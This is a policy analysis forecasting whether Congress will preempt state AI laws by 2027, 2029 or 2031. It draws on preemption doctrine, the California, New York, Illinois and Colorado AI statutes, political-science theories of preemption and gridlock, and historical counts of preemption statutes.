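# Will Congress preempt state AI laws? A forecast from past state patchworks

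## Federal preemption and what is being forecast

In the United States, federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress and the fifty state legislatures can both regulate most of economic life, so a company that sells nationally may face one federal rule on some practice, fifty state rules, or both. Since 2024 several states have passed broad laws on artificial intelligence, and since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried to override them. Companies complain about a patchwork, which is a set of differing state laws on one subject that they all have to obey. Courts can strike down a single state law that violates the Constitution, but removing a whole patchwork takes an act of Congress, and as of 6 December 2026 Congress has not passed one for AI.

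The likelihood and timing of such a statute depend mostly on politics. Forecasting them first requires some legal background, because people use "preempting state AI laws" to describe statutes that would do very different things.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's laws conflict with it. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides preemption into two kinds, express and implied.

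In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended federal control of airfares, also barred states from making laws "relating to" an airline's prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court later held that this clause overrode even state consumer-protection rules against deceptive fare advertising.

Preemption is implied when no clause in the federal statute expressly displaces the state law in dispute, but judges infer that it is displaced. They may infer this when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. Pennsylvania lost its registration scheme for foreigners in 1941 because a federal scheme already filled that field. Judges may also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both governments, or when the state law obstructs a federal aim. For example, federal law forbids makers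 of generic drugs to alter their approved labels, so a state could not hold one liable for failing to add a warning. Judges have often started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace state law, but the Supreme Court has applied it unevenly, and since 2016 has not applied it at all where the statute contains an express preemption clause.

Preemptive statutes also differ in how much they leave to the states. A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. The federal meat inspection statute bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court used it to void California's extra rules for slaughterhouses, even though a slaughterhouse could have followed both. A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. A moratorium bars state laws for a set time, with or without federal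 rules in their place. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate then removed it.

Savings clauses and sunsets soften a preemptive statute. A savings clause lists the state laws that the statute leaves alone. The federal boat safety statute, for instance, preserves injured people's right to sue under state law. But a savings clause can protect less than its wording suggests. The federal car safety statute has one too, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* the Supreme Court threw out a state-law injury claim because it conflicted with federal safety regulations. A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless the legislature renews it. Colorado's newest AI law has a minor sunset, on a rule that the state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing. The rule expires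 on 1 January 2030.

### Limits on Congress and the president

Congress cannot simply order states to stop legislating. The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal statute barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey partly repealed its own gambling ban in 2014 so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with New Jersey and struck down the statute.

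The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress powers to regulate people and companies, but no power to command a state legislature. It had applied this "anticommandeering" rule in 1992, against a federal demand that states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed, and in 1997, against a demand that local police run background checks on handgun buyers. The leagues replied that those were orders to act, whereas the betting statute only prohibited states from doing certain things. The Court called this distinction "empty" and found the statute defective because it "unequivocally dictates what a state legislature may and may not do".

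The leagues' fallback argument was that the statute was ordinary preemption. The Court required a preemption provision to exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress and to be best read as regulating private actors. In the Court's account, Congress gives private parties a right or puts a restriction on them, and a state law that conflicts with it yields. The challenged betting provision did neither, so state law had nothing to conflict with. It gave nobody a federal right to take bets, and a person who opened a sportsbook would not have violated it.

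A preemption clause can be valid even if it is worded as an order to state legislatures. The 1978 airline statute provides that no state "shall enact or enforce" certain laws. The Court read this as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints, and so considered it valid.

*Murphy* does not settle whether a bare moratorium on state AI laws would survive in court. Defenders could present it as a right for developers to operate free of state AI rules, on the airline model. Opponents could answer that a statute with no federal AI rules has the same defect as the betting statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) states the holding strictly, as allowing Congress to preempt only in the course of directly regulating private actors. Drafters therefore have a legal reason to pair any bar on state laws with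 federal duties for AI companies, apart from the votes those duties might win.

The president has less power than Congress to override state AI laws. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe explains in its analysis of the order on state AI laws, and only federal law can preempt state law. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that state laws must be consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes "regardless of White ...", and that the order gives the Justice Department no new power to sue. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that federal agencies cannot override state AI laws either. That is a little too strong as general doctrine. Agency regulations can displace state law, but only under authority that Congress has given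 the agency by statute.

### The state laws at stake

At least 40 states have passed a total of more than 149 key laws on AI or its risks since 2019, according to the Brennan Center. The laws that matter most for the forecast come from four states and fall into two groups.

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for handling "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than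 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

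New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendments bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. It copies most of the California text and adds the country's first requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois lawmakers say the three states together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026).

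The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports (24 hours if danger is imminent) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
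| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

This patchwork is mild compared with others. Latham & Watkins expect that a company already set up for California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. Two of the states also have provisions for accepting compliance with federal rules in place of their own. California's emergency services office may do so for incident reporting if the federal rule is equivalent. Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the whole law but is harder to satisfy, because the federal rule must include equivalent outside audits.

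Colorado regulates the use of AI in decisions about people. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high risk" systems, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the start date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops this requirement, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the new law, which applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, schooling, health care or public benefits. The company must tell the person that it is using such software and explain the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. These duties start on 1 January 2027,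 though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them.

A federal statute could easily override the first group of laws and leave Colorado's alone, or the reverse.

### Four outcomes and three dates

By any given date, one of four things will be true of Congress:

1. It has enacted a sweeping bar, which displaces most state laws written for AI, whether they govern how companies build it or how they use it. Federal rules may or may not take their place. The 2025 House moratorium belongs here.
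2. It has enacted a narrow ceiling, which displaces at least one class of AI law on which two or more states have legislated, such as the safety duties of frontier developers, and leaves most other state AI laws standing.
3. It has enacted a floor-only statute, which puts binding duties on companies that develop AI or use it in decisions about people, and lets states go further.
4. It has enacted no such statute.

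The broadest displacement of state law enacted by the date determines which of the four outcomes applies, so that they do not overlap. A statute that sets a ceiling on developers' safety duties and a floor for hiring software counts as a narrow ceiling. One that imposes federal duties without mentioning state law counts as floor-only, even if judges might later infer some preemption from it. A statute that only attaches conditions to federal grants does not count, because a state can refuse the money and keep its law. The Senate's final version of the 2025 moratorium took that form. A federal statute on driverless cars alone does not count either, because they have their own regulatory history. State laws that apply to AI only incidentally, such as ordinary fraud law, do not count as state AI laws.

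Court rulings and executive action do not affect the forecast's outcome. A ruling that voids SB 53 would not count as preemption by Congress, and a moratorium passed by Congress would still count if the Supreme Court later struck it down under *Murphy*.

The most prominent bipartisan proposal contains a three-year freeze on state laws, so this forecast needs a rule for classifying such freezes. The classification depends on which laws a freeze covers, regardless of its length. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the proposal, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft covers state laws related to AI development. It would probably preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB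 315 and leave most of Colorado's law in place, which makes it a narrow ceiling. A three-year freeze that also covered laws about AI's use would be a sweeping bar. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) suggests a wider reach than the other two accounts do, and the classification would change if a final text confirmed it. A freeze that became law in 2027 and lapsed in 2030 would still count in 2031.

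The dates are 3 January 2027, 3 January 2029 and 3 January 2031, which are 28 days, about 2.1 years and about 4.1 years after 6 December 2026. Each marks the end of a two-year Congress, when bills that have not passed expire and must be reintroduced. Republicans hold both chambers and the presidency until the first date. Democrats are due to control both chambers under a Republican president between the first and second dates. The period between the second and third dates begins just before the winner of the 2028 presidential election takes office.

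### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to inform a forecast. A base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that class. Using base rates helps a forecaster avoid reasoning only from recent news, but much of the judgement then lies in choosing the class, and the forecast can depend on which class is chosen.

*AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) offers one possible reference class, important past technologies, including railroads, electricity, aviation, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet. Bullock argues that in every case, states and the federal government divided authority piece by piece over many years, and Congress or the courts displaced well-defined categories of state law. For example, states began to take over the regulation of electric power in 1907. In 1935, Congress passed the Federal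 Power Act, which put interstate wholesale sales under federal control and left retail sales to the states. A forecaster who used this class would conclude that some federal preemption of AI laws is close to certain in the long run but may take decades.

The same class supports a very different forecast for a sweeping bar. Bullock finds no precedent for preemption as broad as the 2025 moratorium without federal rules to replace the state laws. The 1978 airline statute left state law on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing in place. When Congress did preempt broadly, as with medical devices, it had already built an elaborate federal regime. Bullock is arguing for narrow preemption, so he has reason to stress this pattern, and the lack of a precedent in a handful of cases doesn't show that a sweeping bar is impossible. Still, the pattern suggests that a single probability for "preemption"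 would hide how much the odds depend on its breadth and on whether federal rules replace state law.

A list of famous technologies is also a biased sample, since they are famous partly because they grew large enough for Congress to act. A fairer reference class would be all the subjects on which states legislated first, including those that Congress then left alone. Counting federal bills, most of which die, would lower the estimate further.

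An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a search finds ten past patchworks. Congress ended six of them after an average of ten years, and the other four have lasted a combined 90 years so far. A patchwork-year is one year in which one patchwork existed and Congress could have ended it, so the ten cases supply 150 patchwork-years. Six endings in 150 patchwork-years give an annual hazard of 0.04, which means that each year Congress has about a 4% chance of preempting a patchwork that was still standing when the year began.

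Turning an annual hazard h into a probability over t years takes one more step. Multiplying the two overstates the result, because a patchwork can end only once; a hazard of 0.1 over 20 years would come out at 200%. The right approach is to work out the chance that the patchwork survives. Over one day that chance is 1 − h/365. Over t years it is that number multiplied by itself 365t times, which comes very close to exp(−ht). The probability that Congress has acted by then is the remainder:

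P = 1 − exp(−ht)

With h = 0.04, this gives 0.3% by January 2027, 8% by January 2029 and 15% by January 2031. If the forecaster had looked only at the six patchworks that Congress ended, there would be 60 patchwork-years and the hazard would be 0.10. Leaving out the other four cases would more than double the forecasts, to 0.8%, 19% and 34%.

The formula also assumes that the hazard is the same every day, but in Congress it varies. Members attach unrelated measures to the annual defense bill in December, and a change of party control can suddenly kill or revive a proposal. These swings may average out over several years but not over 28 days, so for the first date the bills moving through Congress are a much better guide than any historical rate. The hazard also counts sweeping bars and narrow ceilings together, so dividing the total between them requires separate evidence about which kind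 Congress enacted when it did act.

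## Theories of when Congress overrides state law

Most scholars who write about preemption ask who wants a federal statute and why. Their theories of demand suggest that a growing patchwork of state AI laws will lead Congress to legislate. Political scientists who study Congress more often ask what stops bills from passing, and their theories of gridlock suggest that Congress usually won't act even as the patchwork grows.

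### Defensive preemption

The main theory of demand for federal legislation comes from DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007). At the time, states were passing climate rules while Congress did nothing. DeShazo and Freeman concluded that the state rules made a federal statute more likely because they led opposing interest groups to turn to Congress at the same time.

Industry usually opposes regulation at any level at first, but some states regulate anyway, and their rules are costly and differ from one another. A company that sells nationally has to meet all of them and can expect more. Eventually a single federal rule looks cheaper than the patchwork, provided that it stops states from setting stricter ones. The company then starts lobbying for such a rule, a strategy called defensive preemption.

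Supporters of regulation have their own reasons to go to Congress. Older theories said they did so because states competing for factories may all weaken their rules and because pollution drifts across state lines. DeShazo and Freeman thought neither reason explained the demand for climate legislation. But a state that cuts its own emissions pays the full cost and barely affects the climate, so environmentalists and state officials still want federal standards that bind the other states. State regulation has reached what DeShazo and Freeman call the "regulatory sweet spot" when both camps want a federal statute at the same time, even if they want different ones.

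The industry half of this theory is older. According to DeShazo and Freeman's summary, Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that carmakers and the soft coal industry helped bring about the first major federal air pollution laws because they feared inconsistent and increasingly strict state rules. Carmakers fared better than the coal industry, because Congress barred every state except California from setting stricter limits than the federal ones for cars, but let all states do so for power plants and factories. An industry's wish for preemption may therefore help produce a federal law that preempts little state law.

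DeShazo and Freeman also tried to explain what kind of law Congress would pass. They thought this depended on the aims of the dominant interest groups, the nature of the problem, and how well each regulatory tool suits the businesses it would regulate. For climate change, they thought these influences favored cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere and does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so environmentalists could accept a scheme that let some plants keep polluting. Companies liked the flexibility and hoped to receive free permits.

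The theory therefore predicts that Congress becomes more likely to act on a patchwork as the state rules grow more numerous, more costly and less alike. It also predicts a trade in which supporters of regulation get federal duties and industry gets preemption. Recent AI proposals follow this pattern. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would freeze state laws and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with heavier federal duties, which would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

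### What happened to the climate prediction

DeShazo and Freeman wrote that federal climate legislation was "likely to soon contain a cap-and-trade regime", a prediction we can check against later events.

By 2009, state climate policy seemed to meet the theory's conditions for federal legislation. *Empowering Local Autonomy and Encouraging Experimentation in Climate Change Governance* (Burger, 2009) reports that ten northeastern and mid-Atlantic states were auctioning permits for power plant emissions, two more regional markets were in preparation, and 21 states had set emissions targets. *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword* (Buzbee, 2009) describes a "broad consensus" that state and local rules had built support for federal legislation, partly by winning over industry opponents.

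In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. It mixed ceilings with floors, as Burger describes, and section 335 barred states from running their own cap-and-trade programs from 2012 through 2017. The bill stalled in the Senate, where it lacked the votes to overcome a Republican filibuster. Democrats gave up on 22 July 2010, according to PolitiFact's *Cap-and-trade a no-go in the House*. Congress has not passed a national cap-and-trade law since. The state rules have meanwhile become hard to remove. Legal Planet's *The Legal Barricades Protecting State Climate Policy* (2025) says the federal government would find it "very challenging" to overturn state limits on power plant emissions.

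DeShazo and Freeman were therefore right about the form of the bill but wrong about whether it would become law. They had set out to explain demand, and one failure can't refute a theory about likelihoods. But they had also argued that state action prompts federal action sooner rather than later, and in the case they chose, it has not done so in 19 years. Rabe (2008) more cautiously observed that state leadership sometimes ends in preemption and sometimes just continues, as it has with occupational licensing and organ donation, and that on climate policy it had so far continued.

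Later writers gave reasons for the failure that also matter for AI. One is that industry support may not bring votes. The bill's main backer was a coalition of businesses and environmental groups that relied on the businesses to win over Republicans. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013) reports that the political scientist Theda Skocpol faulted the coalition for making deals in Congress without also energizing its political base. Defensive preemption explains why companies ask for a statute, but it assumes they can win legislators' votes.

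Another explanation is regional. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston 2014) argues that federal environmental laws pass when states that already want strict rules can gain by imposing them on competitors. Many industrial states were in that position in 1970. In 2002, coal supplied more than 95% of the electricity generated in Wyoming and West Virginia and over half in another 18 states, so a price on carbon would have hurt most states relative to the few that relied on hydroelectric or nuclear power. Johnston was explaining a known result, which is easier than predicting one, and his theory concerns federal floors more than ceilings. If it carries over to AI, California, New York and Illinois should resist a ceiling but favor a floor modeled on their own laws, since it would bind companies elsewhere and add little cost for their own. But companies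 sell AI models everywhere and few states depend on building them, so the regional divide is probably much weaker than it was for coal.

### Why industry has to go to Congress

The legal scholar Roderick Hills, in *Against Preemption* (2007), starts by observing that members of Congress prefer to avoid divisive regulatory questions. The country is so large and varied that almost any position will anger some group of voters. Members can instead do favors for constituents and leave the hard choices to federal agencies.

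A state law can disrupt this arrangement and so help set the federal agenda. Once a state has regulated an industry, the companies need a federal statute to get rid of the rule, and they have the money and lasting interest to keep asking for one. Opponents of preemption, such as consumer groups, have less reason to go to Congress because they can keep what they won in the state. But when the companies ask, opponents publicize the issue, and Congress has to debate openly something it would rather have ignored.

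Hills argued that if courts readily infer preemption from vague federal statutes, companies can win in court and Congress never has to face the question. He therefore wanted courts to require a clear statement from Congress, so that the side best able to seek legislation would have to do so. Issacharoff and Sharkey's *Backdoor Federalization* (2006) shows that companies can win preemption in court, and argues that the Supreme Court has used preemption cases to protect the national market from states whose rules impose costs on everyone else. A court victory for AI companies could make preemption by Congress less likely, because the companies would no longer have a reason to ask for it.

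Hills's argument predicts that for any patchwork, industry will press for preemption and Congress will take it up, but it doesn't predict whether a bill will pass. Because companies are the side seeking a new law, they need a majority or more, while their opponents only need to block the bill. Opponents can also demand more in return for their votes when the state laws they would give up are strong.

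### Three purposes and a window

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, looked for patterns in how Congress had treated earlier technologies. Their article, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, identifies three main purposes of preemption:

- preventing conflicting state laws from splitting up a national industry, as with air travel
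- stopping one outlier state from in effect setting policy for the whole country
- using expertise that the federal government is best placed to build, as with nuclear power and medicines

Under their strict test for acting against an outlier, the state's rule must differ from the others, be poor in substance, and have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Their main example is Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food, which Congress replaced with a much weaker federal rule less than a month after the state law took effect. No other state had such a requirement in force, but about half had bills or ballot measures pending.

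Fu and Phillips-Robins also find that Congress typically replaces the state law it preempts with a federal rule. They suggest this is because working out the federal rule helps Congress decide which state powers to remove. The 1978 airline statute comes closest to an exception among their cases, but the federal government continued to regulate air safety. Like Bullock's history of earlier technologies, this pattern is evidence against Congress passing a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal rule to replace them.

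Fu and Phillips-Robins claim that the best moment for preemption comes after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. Before conflicting laws begin to spread, industry would rather have no rule at all. Carmakers, for example, did not ask for national emissions standards until New York and Pennsylvania began to consider following California. Fu and Phillips-Robins say less about why entrenched laws make preemption harder. Presumably companies that have paid to comply with state laws gain less from replacing them, while state agencies and advocates have more to defend.

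The evidence for this window is thin. It comes mainly from cases in which Congress acted, so it can't be used to count the patchworks that passed through the same stage without congressional action. Climate policy in 2009 seems to be one of them, since state programs were multiplying and several were not yet running. Fu and Phillips-Robins also give no test of when state rules have become entrenched, so it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards by adjusting the window's dates.

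In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that AI had not yet reached the stage where broad preemption made sense. States had passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states had acted against AI-generated sexual imagery, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado had a broad law with extensive duties for developers. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill to regulate the most capable models, and Texas had narrowed a bill that started out much like Colorado's. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought state laws on model development could plausibly conflict but did not yet. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, and that transparency duties would be a sensible start.

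Some of the conditions they assumed soon changed. California's SB 53 became law 20 days after the article appeared, and the New York and Illinois laws followed within a year. Colorado, their best candidate for an outlier, replaced its broad law with a narrower one.

Laws on frontier developers have multiplied, as the window claim requires, but they are so similar that they conflict very little. The outlier argument is weaker than it was in 2025, because Colorado has retreated and Illinois's audit requirement is a modest addition to a shared legislative model. If the window exists, it is probably open for frontier developers now and will narrow over the next two years as the remaining state duties take effect.

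### Gridlock

Theories of gridlock begin with the number of people who can stop a bill. A committee chair can decline to hold a vote on it, which is one reason most bills never reach the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so 41 of the 100 senators can block one by filibuster. The president can veto a bill that passes, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A national rule can therefore fail even when most members of both chambers want it.

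Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) gave this argument a standard form. In his model, senators are numbered from 1, who wants the strictest regulation, to 100, who wants the loosest, and each votes for whichever policy is closer to their own position. A bill that loosens the rules needs the support of senators 41 through 100, so it fails if senator 41 opposes it. A bill that tightens them needs senators 1 through 60, so it fails if senator 60 opposes it. If current policy lies between the positions of those two senators, no bill in either direction can pass. If the president would veto stricter rules, tightening them takes 67 votes, and no bill can pass when current policy lies anywhere between the positions of senators 41 and 67.

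State laws matter in this model because they change current policy. If a few large states pass rules much stricter than senator 41 would like, sixty senators may prefer a looser federal ceiling, and Congress can act. Vermont's labeling law plausibly had this effect. Mild state laws leave policy within the range where no bill can pass, however many states adopt them. By this reasoning, the present state laws on frontier developers are probably too mild to force a federal statute.

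The model places every senator on a single scale from strict to loose, so it leaves out deals that trade one issue for another. Companies may care most about having a single rule, while supporters of regulation care most about having a strong one. A bill that gives both sides what they value most could then get 60 votes, even though no bill that simply tightened or loosened regulation would. DeShazo and Freeman expected this bargain. Gridlock theorists can accept that such bargains exist, but each additional person whose consent is needed can hold out for more.

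The climate bills failed at several of these points. One from Senators Barbara Boxer and Bernie Sanders died in committee, as Johnston notes, and the later House bill failed in the Senate for lack of 60 votes. Supporters might have used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass some measures by simple majority. But in April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats voted to rule that out for climate legislation, according to Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*. Grist also disputes the claim that the bill had 51 supporters in the Senate. The episode is therefore good evidence that bills can fail at many stages, but weaker evidence that Senate rules defeated a majority.

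Freeman later put more weight on these obstacles. Freeman and Spence (2014) write in *Old Statutes, New Problems* that polarization "makes legislation ever harder to pass" and that Congress often leaves agencies to apply old statutes to new problems. LawAI, a legal research institute, made a similar argument about AI before the 2026 midterms. It thought a preemption deal would most likely fail, because the deal would have to overcome a filibuster and satisfy both industry and the groups that want regulation.

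### Where the predictions conflict

The theories differ on how a growing patchwork changes the chance that Congress will preempt state laws in a given year if it hasn't already. Under defensive preemption, that chance should keep rising, since each new and different law adds to industry's costs. If Fu and Phillips-Robins are right about the window, it should rise and then fall as state rules become entrenched. Under gridlock, it should stay low, with occasional jumps when an election changes who can block a bill or a state passes something extreme. For AI, defensive preemption makes 2030 a more likely year for preemption than 2027, while the window claim may make 2027 more likely.

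The theories also differ over what happens when states copy one another. Similar laws spread regulation to more of the country without adding much conflict. Defensive preemption therefore predicts only a modest increase in industry's demand for a federal rule, and perhaps a decrease if the states would otherwise have passed incompatible laws. Hills would still expect companies to go to Congress, because companies may dislike the content of the state rules as much as the differences between them. Under the outlier argument, the number of states with laws matters less than how strict the strictest law is, so a single demanding law in California could do more to bring about preemption than ten copies of SB 53.

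The theories also differ on the supporters of regulation. DeShazo and Freeman argue that these supporters remain dissatisfied with state laws and want Congress to act, whereas Hills argues that they need Congress less and can refuse a weak deal. Roll Call reports that one AI safety group has already said the Obernolte–Trahan draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That objection fits Hills's account, but a group that wants a federal law might also object in order to get a stronger one.

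For the next two years, the theories differ most on the effect of divided government. Gridlock theories predict little legislation when Democrats run both chambers and a Republican president can veto their bills. But Fu and Phillips-Robins find that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan, and two of the laws they studied passed under divided government. A Democratic Congress and President George H. W. Bush agreed on national nutrition labels in 1990, after legislators wrote tough federal rules and let states enforce them. A Republican Congress and President Barack Obama overrode Vermont's labeling law in 2016. Preemption can therefore pass under divided government, but a sweeping bar on state laws with no federal duties is much harder to pass than a narrow ceiling that gives both parties something they want.

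## Counts of preemption statutes and of bills that pass

Congress has enacted hundreds of statutes that override state law, but in 2023 and 2024 it passed fewer than 2% of the bills its members introduced. A forecaster who looked only at the first number would expect Congress to preempt state AI laws before long, but would nearly rule it out after looking only at the second.

### Inventories of preemption statutes

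The most detailed inventory is *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority*, a 1992 report by the now-defunct U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations. It lists 439 significant preemption statutes since 1789, more than half of them enacted in 1969 or later. Congress passed only 30 of them before 1900, compared with 47 in the 1960s, 108 in the 1970s and 100 in the 1980s.

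Researchers built the list by going through the official collection of federal laws. They included a law if its text displaced state or local authority, if a court had found it preemptive, or if committee reports showed that Congress meant it to preempt. Where there were no reports or rulings, they included laws with federal standards so detailed that conflict with state law was unavoidable. They left out conditions on federal grants, as this forecast does, and most re-enactments of an existing preemption.

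The resulting list ranges from environmental floors to statutes that shut states out entirely. One entry is a provision on realistic-looking toy guns in a 1988 law on federal energy management. The researchers warned that they had not searched every court decision, so the list probably misses some statutes.

The bigger problem for a forecast about AI is that the inventory doesn't record how many states had already legislated on each subject. The commission observed that preemption usually displaces state or local laws already in force, but it did not count the statutes that ended a patchwork of state laws.

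Later counts are harder to reconcile. The Center for the Study of Federalism's encyclopedia article *Preemption* (2006) gives 79 statutes for the 1990s and 18 for 2000 through 2003, for a running total of 492. Joseph Zimmerman, a political scientist who had helped lead the research for the 1992 inventory, counted 64 preemption acts from 2001 through 2005 in *Congressional Preemption During the George W. Bush Administration* (2007). If both counts followed the same rules, at least 46 of those 64 acts would have to date from 2004 and 2005. The rules probably differed. Zimmerman's 64 include five acts that extended sunset provisions, which another researcher might not count as new preemptions. The publisher's description of his later book, *Innovative Congressional Minimum Standards Preemption Statutes* (2016), gives a total of over 700.

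### Counts from inside Congress

Congressional staff have made narrower counts. *Preemptions in Federal Legislation in the 106th Congress* (Finlayson, Hall and Lex, 2001) uses the files of the Congressional Budget Office, which reviews nearly all bills that committees approve, except spending bills, for mandates on states. The office treats an explicit preemption as a mandate not to do something. The paper lists explicit preemptions in 23 of the 580 laws Congress enacted in 1999 and 2000, or 4%. It leaves out implied preemption, because that often becomes clear only years later, when agencies write rules or courts decide cases.

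The House Committee on Government Reform Minority Staff's *Congressional Preemption of State Laws and Regulations* (2006) reports that the House and Senate voted 57 times to preempt state law from January 2001 through May 2006, and that 27 of the resulting bills became law. Democratic staff wrote it for Representative Henry Waxman to show that Republicans were overriding the states after promising to defer to them. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's lists and added cases from committee staff, the Congressional Record and groups that opposed preemption.

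The staff had a political reason to reach a high count, and they even included laws that moved cases from state to federal courts. They still found fewer than half as many laws as Zimmerman did for nearly the same years.

| Count | Period | Statutes | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations | 1970–1989 | 208 | 10.4 |
| Center for the Study of Federalism | 1990–1999 | 79 | 7.9 |
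| Finlayson and colleagues | 1999–2000 | 23 | 11.5 |
| Zimmerman | 2001–2005 | 64 | 12.8 |
| House Committee on Government Reform Minority Staff | January 2001–May 2006 | 27 | 5.0 |

Newer figures cover all mandates on states and localities, including orders to act as well as preemptions. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2023* (Crews 2023), the Competitive Enterprise Institute's yearly critique of federal regulation, cites a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) total of 190 laws with such mandates from 2006 through 2019, or about 14 a year. *A Review of CBO's Activities in 2014* gives 16 for that year, out of 224 laws. About half of the mandates CBO identified in 1999 and 2000 were preemptions. If that share held, Congress was still passing roughly seven preemptive laws a year in the 2010s.

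These counts all suggest that Congress overrides some state law several times a year. It has done so under divided government too. Democrats controlled both chambers under a Republican president in 1990 and 1991, as they are due to again from January 2027, and Congress passed 25 of the statutes in the 1992 inventory in those two years. A Republican Congress and a Democratic president enacted the 23 laws of 1999 and 2000. But Congress is more polarized now, and some of the earlier statutes set minimum standards that Democrats wanted anyway.

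### How a bill's chances change as it advances

Members of Congress introduced nearly 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015, and 2,513 of them (3.6%) became law, according to John Nay, a researcher who built a statistical model of lawmaking. In 2023 and 2024, the rate was down to about 1.7%, with 274 laws passed out of more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions. The rate fell partly because Congress now packs many measures into a few very long laws.

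Most bills die in committee, so those that clear it are much more likely to become law. Finlayson and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the committee-approved bills with preemptions became law in 1999 and 2000. This figure is rough because their total of 80 such bills includes some double-counting, as the budget office often reviewed several versions of the same bill, and because a few of the 23 preemptive laws were not among the 80.

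A preemption bill that has passed one chamber has better odds still. The House Committee on Government Reform Minority Staff found that 27 of 57 had become law, or 47%, and Congress still had seven months to pass more of them. The rate varied by subject:

- On social policy, such as abortion and guns, seven of ten bills became law.
- On consumer protection, five of ten did.
- On health, safety and the environment, only five of 15 did.

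State AI laws most resemble the second and third groups, which together come to 10 of 25, or 40%. Based on this small sample, an AI preemption bill that passed the House might still be more likely to fail than to become law.

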